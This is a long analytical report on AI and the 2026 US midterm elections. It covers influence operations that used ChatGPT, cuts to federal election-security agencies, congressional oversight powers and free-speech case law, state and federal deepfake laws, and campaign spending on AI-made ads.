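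OpenAI wrote that the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm running influence campaigns for hire, but that it could not identify the firm. It did not establish who the client was either. The subject and timing make the Iranian government an obvious suspect, but finding accounts in Iran does not show that the government was responsible. The Jerusalem Post missed that distinction when it wrote in its headline that "Iran spread" the disinformation. If a foreign influence campaign has to involve a state or its agents, this was probably one, but OpenAI did not prove it.

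### Warning the editors

Editors most needed a warning. OpenAI contacted PeaceVoice, which then tightened its existing ban on AI-written submissions, according to its director, Tom Hastings. Middle East Monitor removed the articles it had published under the invented names, which numbered at least 21. Daily Kos, a large liberal website, also removed its articles, which had appeared in a community section where staff do not check contributions before publication. Both sites said they were reviewing their procedures.

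Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not publicly name the outlets. It did publish the seven bylines, which anyone could search for. That seems a sensible compromise, since editors could check their archives for the names without OpenAI publicly embarrassing small local papers.

The warning might have come sooner. The follower counts date from August, so OpenAI was probably investigating before the Florida column appeared on September 22. OpenAI may not have known about PeaceVoice in August, and contacting every outlet early could have alerted the operators. Still, privately sending a few opinion editors a list of suspect names that month would have had little downside.

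Exposure also harms the outlets involved. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said that members of its community already accused one another of being bots or fake accounts just because they disagreed. A real case gives them a reason to continue making those accusations.

### Two Russian campaigns

In August, OpenAI exposed a different kind of front, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts promoting the institute. The institute's website featured research papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

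ChatGPT had a smaller part in this campaign than in the Iranian one. It wrote social media posts that sent people to the site, but not the site's own text, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Some of that text seemed to be machine-translated from the work of a Slavic-language speaker, and much of the academic work was copied and credited to the wrong people. OpenAI found the rest of the campaign by following the posts, and would have had no reason to look at the institute if the operators had written the posts themselves.

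Someone without access to any company's data could also have raised the alarm by calling one of the experts the institute listed as affiliates. The list included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations. None of those experts had heard of the institute, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center wrote in the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

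The Russian campaign in the October report, "Dark Clark", relied even more on people. Its operators ran a supposed research centre on Latin America's Indian diaspora and hired local staff, who produced most of its material. The staff apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, a more tangible effect than anyone has shown for the Iranian articles. OpenAI saw signs of a link to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but did not formally attribute the campaign to it.

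These cases suggest that banning ChatGPT accounts slows a campaign but doesn't necessarily end it. The Burke Institute lost the accounts it used to write publicity, but the Latin American centre still had its staff. OpenAI said that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. It compared the Iranian bylines to "Alice Donovan", a journalist invented for a Russian campaign that came to light in 2017.

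OpenAI has found about 30 covert operations in two and a half years, or one a month, and may have missed others. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that has published no cases had fewer users running such operations, searched less, or kept its findings private.

### The federal agencies and the cuts from 2025

Federal agencies can obtain information that companies lack. An intelligence service may have intercepted the client's instructions to the firm that OpenAI could not identify, and the FBI can demand payment records. Before 2025, the FBI had a Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had the Foreign Malign Influence Center to bring together the agencies' findings. CISA trained and advised election offices and funded the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a free and voluntary service that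 sent those offices warnings about threats.

The Trump administration cut back all of them. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the ODNI centre. Warner wrote in the May letter that the administration had dismissed more than a third of CISA's career workforce in early 2025 and halted all the agency's election security work (Office of Sen. Warner, *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS*, 2026). The EI-ISAC lost its federal money in March 2025 and has since offered limited services to offices that pay for membership.

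Three letters from Democrats trace what happened as the midterms approached.

- **May 6.** Warner objected to a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 that would remove fourteen CISA election security employees and the programme's entire budget. He asked how many staff still worked only on elections and what help they had given states since January 2025.
- **June 9.** Warner, Padilla and Peters wrote that ODNI officials had briefed some Senate staff on May 8, but that the FBI and CISA had not met requests for briefings. In the letter, released by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), they called ODNI's preparations "still in their infancy". They said they had received no intelligence reports on election threats, despite legal requirements to provide them.
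- **September 2.** Padilla and Morelle wrote that CISA had given the EI-ISAC none of the election security money approved in April. The letter, from the Office of Sen. Padilla (2026), acknowledged that CISA was beginning to rehire staff but predicted that it would not finish before November 3.

Congress put its instruction to continue the EI-ISAC in a statement accompanying the spending law. Such statements generally bind an agency less firmly than the law's own text, so the lawmakers' September complaint had a stronger case that the administration was ignoring Congress's wishes than that it was breaking the law.

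The administration gave several reasons for its cuts. Bondi wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and end what she saw as a risk of "weaponization". Gabbard called the ODNI centre redundant and accused the previous administration of using it to justify suppressing speech. Republicans had long criticised CISA's election work, particularly after it publicly contradicted false claims about the 2020 vote, according to Nextgov's *Senator warns CISA election security pullback could leave midterms vulnerable* (2026). On the midterms, the White House told the New York Times in March 2026 that the whole administration was "laser-focused" on the safety and security of elections. The Department of Homeland Security and CISA did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the May and September letters.

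The concern about speech deserves a serious answer when an agency judges what Americans post, but it is a much weaker reason to stop funding the EI-ISAC's security training or its warnings about hackers. On April 29 the administration's own general in charge of US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency testified that it was reasonable to expect foreign adversaries to try to interfere in the midterms.

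The letters are political documents by members of the opposition, but the main cuts are well established. The effect of the cuts is harder to measure. Officials in Michigan and Georgia said in April that election offices might be far less prepared. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, accused the department of "actively sabotaging elections" in a statement to NPR, but he was also confident that the states would run secure elections without the money.

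### A warning with nowhere to go

Suppose that on the Friday before the election, an AI developer finds foreign accounts drafting posts about broken voting machines in one county. It can ban the accounts, but it also wants the county clerk to be ready. In earlier elections, a developer could pass such a tip to federal officials, who could compare it with their own intelligence, check whether anyone was preparing the same story for other counties, and warn the clerk through a familiar channel.

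Without that channel, the company has to find the right person in one of thousands of election offices. A clerk who gets an urgent email from a stranger claiming to investigate threats for an AI company, with an attachment to open, has been trained to delete it. If she calls the state election office to check, someone there may know whom to ask, but the office may be about to close for the weekend while early voting is under way.

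The problem is similar when the clerk notices something herself. She may see a new account asking odd questions about her voting machines and have no way of knowing that six other counties have seen it too. Each report looks trivial on its own. Small counties are the most likely to be unable to afford EI-ISAC membership, and without it they lose their easiest way to compare reports with other counties.

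Companies can still report influence campaigns to the federal government. OpenAI said it had shared information about the Iranian campaign with the relevant authorities. But the three senators wrote in June that the administration had taken "no meaningful steps" to coordinate information sharing between agencies or to make sure that the information reached election officials and companies in time. If that was still true in October, a company that had reported a campaign to the authorities could not assume that county election officials had heard about it.

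States can cheaply repair part of this by keeping verified phone numbers for every clerk and for a named contact at each large company, and testing them before the election. States can't replace classified intelligence, however, because they have no means of collecting it, as Warner pointed out in May. Companies have lost many of the staff who used to answer such calls, and lawyers dispute how far officials may go in asking a platform to act.

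The EI-ISAC was most useful against hackers, for instance when someone broke into a county's email. For a campaign like the Iranian one, the losses at the FBI and ODNI probably matter more than the cuts to the EI-ISAC, because the FBI and ODNI offices were better placed to find out who had paid for the campaign.

### Whose attribution voters would believe

A federal announcement like the 2024 one about the Bucks County ballot video helps only if people believe the agencies, and by 2026 many Democrats no longer did. In a televised speech in July, Trump described weaknesses in American elections but offered no new evidence that anyone had compromised the 2020 result. Gabbard's office had also taken possession of voting machines in Puerto Rico to test them.

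News From The States reported that Democrats feared Trump would allege foreign interference after a defeat. Quick access to senior intelligence officials would let them ask whether the evidence supported the allegation. But they might not be able to tell the public the answer, because it might be classified, and the officials would still work for the president.

Distrust would also weaken a true warning. If the administration had discovered a real Iranian campaign two days after losing the House, many voters would have seen the announcement as an excuse. Companies are an imperfect substitute because they see only part of a campaign, have business before the same administration, and choose which cases to publish.

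An attribution is easier to trust when readers can check some of it and it claims no more than the evidence supports. OpenAI's October report did fairly well on both, since it pointed to location data on other companies' services and did not name the client. Companies should also say plainly that a hundred articles under false names are not evidence that anyone altered a ballot.

In both October campaigns, the operators used what OpenAI called "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their success, presumably to impress whoever was paying them. Someone who wanted to cast doubt on an election could quote these exaggerated claims as proof that foreigners had swung it. A company that publishes them should therefore include the real numbers of views and replies.

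## What lawmakers can require and what they can only ask

No law required OpenAI to look for the seven invented journalists or publish what it found. Most of the safeguards the four Democrats wanted in October were also voluntary. Congress can press companies to adopt them in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Who can use it | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
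| Public letter | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Hearing | The committee's majority, which picks the subject and most witnesses | Bad publicity, unless a subpoena compels attendance |
| Subpoena | The committee's majority, through its chair or a vote | A finding of contempt, then a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Whatever penalty the law sets |

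A subpoena can force a company to provide documents and testimony, but only a statute can make it change its product. Republicans held the majority in both chambers in October 2026, so they decided which hearings to hold and controlled the subpoenas. Padilla had introduced a bill in June but could not make the Senate vote on it.

Members of the minority can also ask independent watchdogs to investigate. Bardella (2026), in *THE REPORT*, a newsletter that follows Democratic oversight, lists several such requests from around the time of the letter. In one, Padilla and Senator Dick Durbin asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate the FBI. House Democrats also released a report on immigration officers' body cameras. They had requested it from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. But these watchdogs mainly examine the government,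 so they could not have obtained Meta's staffing figures for the four Democrats.

The executive branch used compulsory powers on AI companies that month, but for a different purpose. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about AI security incidents and their safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic executives testify.

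Lawmakers in the majority often start with a letter too. In 2024, when Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee and Senator Amy Klobuchar chaired the Rules Committee, they wrote to the heads of Meta, X, Google's parent Alphabet, Twitch and Discord. They urged the companies to put more resources into content moderation, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar Warner Urge Major Tech Companies to Address Election Related Misinformation*. The companies knew that the two chairs could follow up with a hearing, which the Democrats who wrote in October 2026 could do only if their party won the election.

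### What changes on January 3, 2027

Democrats won both chambers. Ranking members usually become chairs when their party takes control, so the four signers would normally be in line to lead the committees on elections and intelligence. Many House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the ranking member's consent.

Republicans have already used subpoenas to get documents from these companies. In February 2023 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for their communications with the government about content moderation, to find out whether officials had made them remove too much. That July he threatened to hold Zuckerberg in contempt, then suspended the effort after Meta handed over more documents. Democrats could use the same power to investigate whether the companies have stopped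 moderating enough.

The most useful information to seek would be the figures that House members requested from Meta in August, such as election staffing since 2020 and average response times to election officials. Internal documents could also show whether managers had warned that a cut would leave false posts up for longer. This information would come too late for the midterms, but it could settle much of the argument about backsliding before the 2028 election.

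A committee needs a legislative purpose for its demands and can't use a subpoena simply to punish a company. If a company defies a subpoena, criminal contempt charges depend on the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump until January 2029 and might decline to prosecute on behalf of Democrats. The House or Senate can sue instead, but a lawsuit can take months or years.

In late November, the Democrats' firmest plans concerned the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, had promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company. Hendrix and Jackson keep a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue. The list has a category for platforms, privacy and elections, but its newest entries were about Nvidia. Any inquiry into election safeguards will have to compete with the Nvidia investigation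 for staff and hearing time.

Warner and Padilla had already written to prediction-market companies, which let people bet on events such as elections, in August. They questioned the companies about paying influencers who had spread false claims of widespread election fraud. *Sen. Mark Warner and Sen. Alex Padilla Demand Answers* (lowkell, 2026), a post on the blog Blue Virginia, quotes the senators as "seriously alarmed". The two could pursue this inquiry with subpoenas in January. The subpoenas would concern the companies' own marketing payments, a less delicate subject than why a platform left a user's post online.

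### The objection that such letters are censorship

Critics call this kind of letter jawboning, or informal pressure by officials on private companies to restrict speech. The First Amendment bars the government from censoring most speech, including much false speech, but it does not bind private companies. An official may therefore be able to get a company to delete a post that she could not lawfully order it to delete.

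Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued at an October 8, 2025, hearing titled "Shut Your App" that the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to silence Americans. He put much of the blame on CISA and promised a bill that would let people sue officials who applied such pressure.

Statements by the companies partly supported him. In September 2025 Google told Jordan's committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it about COVID-19 videos that did not break its rules, and called such pressure "unacceptable and wrong". Zuckerberg had written to the same committee in 2024 that officials "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 posts, including satire. But he added that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", in a letter that The Federalist's *Democrat Senators Demand Big Tech Censor Americans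 Ahead Of Election* quotes at length. His letter is good evidence that officials applied pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure changed what the company took down.

In 2024, five Democratic senators led by Ben Ray Luján sent 11 companies a letter much like the October one, asking how they planned to deal with election disinformation. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, attacked the letter. Jason Snead of Honest Elections Project Action, a conservative group, told the magazine that the senators wanted companies "to do what government cannot". He also argued that liberal politicians label their opponents' mere support for voter identification laws as disinformation.

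Snead's point about definitions is hard to dismiss, because a politician who asks companies to remove "disinformation" has an interest in what counts as disinformation. Warner was himself running for re-election in October 2026. Asking companies to remove wrong polling dates gives him little partisan advantage, since officials publish the right ones. But companies must use more judgement when he asks them to act against foreign influence campaigns or deceptive AI content, and they might make decisions to please him.

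However, the magazine made the 2024 request look broader than it was. The senators had asked how companies would "de-amplify and/or remove" false election content "when in violation of their policies". The article quotes both phrases, but its subtitle omits the second and refers to whatever the senators "deem to be" disinformation. The senators' letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren, set an October 3 deadline for answers to a list of questions, starting with how the companies enforced their existing policies.

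Defenders of these letters reply that a request without a threat is protected speech. Legislators keep their First Amendment rights in office, and a senator who thinks Facebook is neglecting voters may tell the company so. If courts banned such requests, a county clerk might hesitate to report a post with the wrong election date. Republicans make such requests too. Lawler joined a Democrat in asking AI companies how they caught errors about candidates and whether they would correct them.

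Cruz has applied his principle to his own party. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the Republican chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on ABC and said companies could handle it "the easy way or the hard way". The FCC licenses television stations. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours, and Cruz compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat.

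### Where the courts draw the line

An official may legally try to persuade a company to drop someone's speech, but may not coerce it by threatening punishment. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for young people, reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books.

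The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court held that its system amounted to unconstitutional censorship because a distributor would reasonably take the notices as threats. The Court still allowed some informal contact between officials and businesses, such as advice on how to comply with a valid law.

*NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous decision from 2024, concerned a regulator with much more direct power. The National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurance industry, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unconstitutional coercion if true. It considered four things, none of them decisive by itself:

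- the official's wording and tone;
- her power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the message mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

The justices did not decide whether Vullo had made the offer, because the case had not reached trial. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

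*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, came closest to the subject of the October letter, but the Court did not decide whether the alleged government pressure was lawful. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. They needed to link particular removals to particular officials and show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The platforms had often used their own judgement, and had begun restricting such posts before many of their contacts with officials.

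People on both sides have overstated this result. The Court did not decide whether the officials had behaved lawfully or had censored anyone. Three dissenting justices would have decided that question and ruled for one of the users.

In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Amazon a letter complaining that its search results promoted a book with false claims about COVID-19, and called the company's conduct "potentially unlawful". The book's authors and publisher sued. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to order her to retract the letter. It considered the letter an attempt at persuasion, partly because a senator acting alone has no power to punish Amazon and partly because Warren had not threatened any consequence. The ruling came at an early stage of the case, but it guides federal trial courts in California, where Meta, Google, OpenAI and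 Anthropic have their headquarters.

### The October letter and a more threatening one

The line Targeted News Service published from the October letter reads like persuasion. To "strongly urge" companies to enhance their efforts is forceful, but the line names no post, speaker or penalty, and the signers had no power to punish a company. The wording is lawful under the standards of *Vullo* and *Kennedy v. Warren*, and a court would probably not find it a close case.

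An exaggerated complaint is not a threat, though a critic could point to Warner's tone. On October 21 he told Virginia reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter", apparently the same one, to 25 of the largest technology companies. He accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes, and said that "they have hugely failed at this" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). The accusation goes too far, since signers of the 2024 Tech Accord had promised only to "seek" to deal with such fakes, and only through 2024.

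The companies also knew that the four lawmakers might be chairing committees within three months. *Bantam Books* shows that an official without formal power can still coerce, so their minority status was not a complete defence against a claim of coercion. In that case, though, the Rhode Island notices mentioned prosecution and the police followed them up.

If the four lawmakers had instead written, "Remove every post alleging fraud in the count by Friday, or in January we will subpoena your executives until you do," the demand would probably have been unconstitutional. It would have ordered companies to suppress a political opinion, along with any true reports of fraud, and threatened a penalty for refusing. Simply announcing January hearings on how companies handled false voting information would be much safer legally, because Congress needs such facts to write laws and the companies could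 not avoid the hearings by deleting posts.

Even with the threatening version of the letter, someone whose post was removed would struggle to win a lawsuit. *Murthy* would require her to show that the threat, rather than the company's own rules, caused the removal. The company could sue more easily but might prefer not to anger a future chair. The Constitution also gives members of Congress broad immunity for official acts such as hearings and subpoenas, so a court might condemn the letter but be unable to stop the subpoena.

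### Laws against deceiving voters

Companies could legally ignore the October letter, although posting false voting information is sometimes illegal. The Supreme Court noted in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, and many states have done so. In Virginia, for example, it is a crime to knowingly give a voter false information about the date or place of an election in order to stop her from voting. Such a law does not cover a chatbot that gives an old deadline by mistake, because nobody intended to deceive the voter.

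Federal law has no equally direct ban. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, a far-right social media figure, posted images falsely telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. Prosecutors charged him under a civil rights law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights. A jury convicted him in 2023, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. That law therefore does not cover someone who invents the same lie and posts it alone.

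In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden robocall, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The FCC had fined him $6 million, but that was for disguising the number the calls came from. Telephone rules would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on Facebook.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers dispute whether it also covers text that a company's chatbot generates. Congress could amend Section 230, but the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about what to show are a form of speech. A law ordering platforms to remove all misleading election posts would therefore face a First Amendment challenge from the companies as well as their users.

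### State deepfake laws and federal attempts to override them

More than half the states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Most require a disclosure or ban deceptive content for a set period before an election. An early law, passed in Texas in 2019, made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate. Such a law might deter a local campaign but can do little to stop someone working from Russia.

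California went further in 2024, with one law that banned people from distributing certain deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an imitation of her voice, sued, and X later joined the challenge. The ban's labelling rule for parody would have required a notice that filled Kohls's whole screen. A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode the law on platforms.

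The ruling does not invalidate other states' laws, but similar bans may be vulnerable too. X also sued to block Minnesota's ban. Requiring developers to record where an image came from should be easier to defend, because no one has to decide whether the image is misleading. California's separate provenance law, which had taken effect by the time of the Brennan Center's autumn tests, imposes this kind of requirement.

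Federal election rules cover even less. Campaigns must say who paid for an advertisement, but no federal law requires them to disclose that they made it with AI. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on deepfakes, saying that an existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as their opponents applies whatever technology they use. That ban covers candidates and their agents, so it generally does not apply to activists with no link to a campaign. The commission lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could not vote on enforcement for the rest of that year.

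In his March letter to technology companies (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), Warner called voluntary efforts "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" and relied partly on a "patchwork of state laws" to fill the gap. The House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them. His order listed subjects that the legislation should leave to the states, including child safety but not elections. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so existing laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them.

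In October 2026, Congress was still considering whether to override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a draft bill on testing advanced models that would override some of these laws, including California's law on the safety of the most powerful models. After criticism, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the company would revise the wording on state laws. An override limited to model safety laws would leave deepfake laws in place, but one that covered every state rule on AI products could also remove California's provenance requirement, which has no federal equivalent.

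### Padilla and Merkley's bill

Padilla and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon introduced the Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act in June 2026. *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, from Padilla's office, lists six main provisions, only two of which concern AI-made content. One would ban people from trying to stop someone from voting by knowingly distributing false AI-generated content about the time, place or manner of a federal election, or about who may vote. The other would ban deepfakes of election officials and workers.

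The remaining four concern voter rolls. At the Trump administration's request, at least 25 states had given the federal government their voter data to check against SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security database for verifying immigration status. Padilla's office describes the database as "riddled with errors" and never designed for this use. The bill would:

- bar states from removing voters without adequate, verified information that they are ineligible;
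- stop the federal government from comparing its personal data with state or local data to decide who may vote;
- let voters sue the federal government if such a check cost them their registration;
- have the GAO study how accurate the checks are.

The ban on false voting information would partly fill the gap left by the Mackey case, because prosecutors would not have to prove a conspiracy. But it covers only AI-made content. A false voting date typed by hand would mislead voters just as badly, but the person who typed it would be no easier to prosecute than before.

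The two AI provisions carry different free-speech risks. A ban limited to deliberate lies about voting procedures fits what the Supreme Court said in 2018. The ban on deepfakes of officials is more open to a free-speech challenge, because many secretaries of state are elected politicians and some run for governor. Without a clear exception for satire, a court could object to it for the reasons the California judge gave.

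Republicans are more likely to object to the provisions on voter rolls. Supporters of the SAVE checks see them as a way to find noncitizens who registered illegally, and the bill would forbid even an accurate comparison. If errors are the main problem, Congress could require officials to confirm each match before acting on it.

The bill would also do little to enforce the October letter. It is aimed at the federal government and people who spread fakes, and none of its listed provisions would require companies to label images, answer clerks' calls or rehire fact-checkers.

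All five Senate sponsors of Padilla and Merkley's bill were Democrats in a Republican-led chamber, and it did not become law before the midterms. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the two senators would have to reintroduce it after January 3. It would probably go to the Rules Committee, which Padilla is in line to chair, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump would also have an obvious reason to veto limits on his own administration's programme. A separate bill on deceptive AI content might have a better chance. In 2024 the Rules Committee approved a bill by Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, but the full Senate never voted on it.

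## What the companies did and what happened in the election

Congress had passed none of these bills by November 3, so the companies could choose whether to act on the four Democrats' letter, and they had two weeks to do so.

OpenAI made the clearest changes around that time, adding official voting data to ChatGPT and introducing its cartoon rule. Neither is good evidence that the letter worked. OpenAI had announced the data partnership in May, and the Brennan Center published its tests of the cartoon rule two days after news of the letter came out, so OpenAI must have started building the rule well before then. NewsGuard's results for OpenAI's new image generator showed that not every late change was an improvement.

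On November 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* that companies were under pressure to protect the election as more Americans turned to AI for information. By then, civil society groups, House members and researchers had pressed the companies, as had the four Democrats. It would therefore be hard to credit a company's change to one letter, even if the company first thought of it on October 21. A written reply to the lawmakers wouldn't show that the letter caused a change, because a company can present its existing plan as a response. A dated internal order for extra reviewers would be much better evidence, and a committee could ask for one in January.

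### Two videos about James Talarico

In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico faced an open attack made with AI and a covert one linked to a foreign state.

Talarico's Republican opponent, state attorney general Ken Paxton, posted an attack advertisement on X under his own name. According to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), it showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race" and said he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

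Talarico also made the fakes an issue in his own campaign. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply ad in which he walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the Republican attacks and says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton is "bad enough". Another Talarico ad, about data centres in Texas, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

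The covert attack was the October 20 video, linked to Russia, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. He could answer Paxton by name and ask voters to punish him for lying, but he could not do the same to the people behind the video, who had not identified themselves.

The two videos also need different safeguards. A platform that removes a candidate's own advertisement is interfering in a campaign, so it should probably do no more than label it. It can remove the other video, whether or not it was made with AI, because the people who posted it hid who they were. No one knows how many votes either video changed.

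The reach of the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists is slightly better documented. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said its articles "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. But few people responded to the operation's social media comments.

Tests are more useful than a list of incidents for studying false voting information from chatbots, because hardly anyone but the voter who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Journalists can find copies of a fake video, but a voter who gets Arizona's old deadline for confirming a signature from a chatbot may never learn why officials didn't count her ballot. The June tests showed that chatbots made such errors, but didn't measure how many voters acted on them.

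President Trump, one of the most prominent sources of false claims about the election, did not need AI to make them. He was still alleging "rampant" voter fraud a week before the vote, according to PBS News' *5 expert takeaways on 2026 midterm election security* (2026). Watermarks and image rules do not address false claims that a president makes in his own words.

### How much campaigns spent on AI-made advertising

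The best figures on AI use in the 2026 campaign are for advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, kept a running list of those that campaigns and their allies had made or altered with AI.

| Date | AI-made ads | Money spent on them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 campaign | | Under $50,000 | Rogelberg |
| To September 4, 2026 | At least 164 | At least $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) |
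| To October 11, 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Rogelberg |
| Published November 12, 2026 | | $187 million | Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* |

Deck, citing the journalism institute Poynter, wrote in Nieman Lab that the 2026 total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ratio is so large mainly because campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads before. The $187 million covers promoting the ads but not making them. AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, projected in 2025 that all political ads for the midterms would cost about $10.8 billion. On that projection, AI-made ads would be less than 2 percent of the total.

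The Wesleyan researchers called their October figure "almost certainly" an underestimate because AI is hard to detect, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Some of the growth between dates may also come from researchers finding older ads that they had missed.

Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending in the October count. Deck's later figure, 90 percent of the ads, is hard to reconcile with that count. Republicans had about 178 of the 220 ads on October 11, so they would have needed about 200 more, with no new Democratic ads, to reach 90 percent. A rise from 88 to 90 percent of the spending would have been much easier, so the later figure may describe spending, or it may come from a different way of counting.

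Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new techniques slowly because they fear annoying their own supporters, and that Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI reduced that risk. The advantage may not last. In a Gallup poll, 63 percent of Republicans opposed building data centres near them, although people who oppose a nearby data centre may not object to AI-made ads.

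### Open use and deception

More than 70 percent of the 220 ads did not disclose that they contained AI. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame the patchwork of state laws for many of the missing disclosures.

The 70 percent figure covers everything from an AI-made handshake used in place of stock footage to an imitation of a real candidate, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of the ads deceived viewers about what they were seeing. A separate count of undisclosed ads showing speeches the candidate never gave would be more useful, because those might mislead many people, while an undisclosed handshake misleads hardly anybody.

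Some of the imitations were too strange to pass for real footage. One ad showed James Fishback, who ran in Florida's Republican primary for governor, hosting Iranian leaders who attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Solender (2026) also mentions defaced Bibles and upscale dinners in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*.

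Xinhua, China's state news agency, used several of these ads to illustrate its claim that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds". That description is too loose, because paid ads with an identifiable sponsor, even false and nasty ones, are different from a foreign government's fake news site. Xinhua also has its own reasons to make American elections look chaotic.

Ridout warned that a false claim in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise that the ad was made with AI. Viewers may understand that Talarico never sat for a video with a crayon but still believe that he holds the Bible in contempt, and a "made with AI" label does not correct that belief.

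### The warnings and the result

The warnings had started months earlier. In June, PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) cited figures from the cybersecurity company Check Point showing that people had registered about 1,300 web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January. Criminals use such addresses to imitate official sites, but campaigns, newspapers and election offices also register them, so the count is evidence more of an opportunity for fraud than of actual fraud.

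In early October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* recalled that experts had expected 2024 to be the "first AI election" and had warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concluded that those predictions had not come true. That history justifies some scepticism about the 2026 warnings, but campaign spending on AI-made ads rose from under $50,000 in 2024 to $187 million in 2026.

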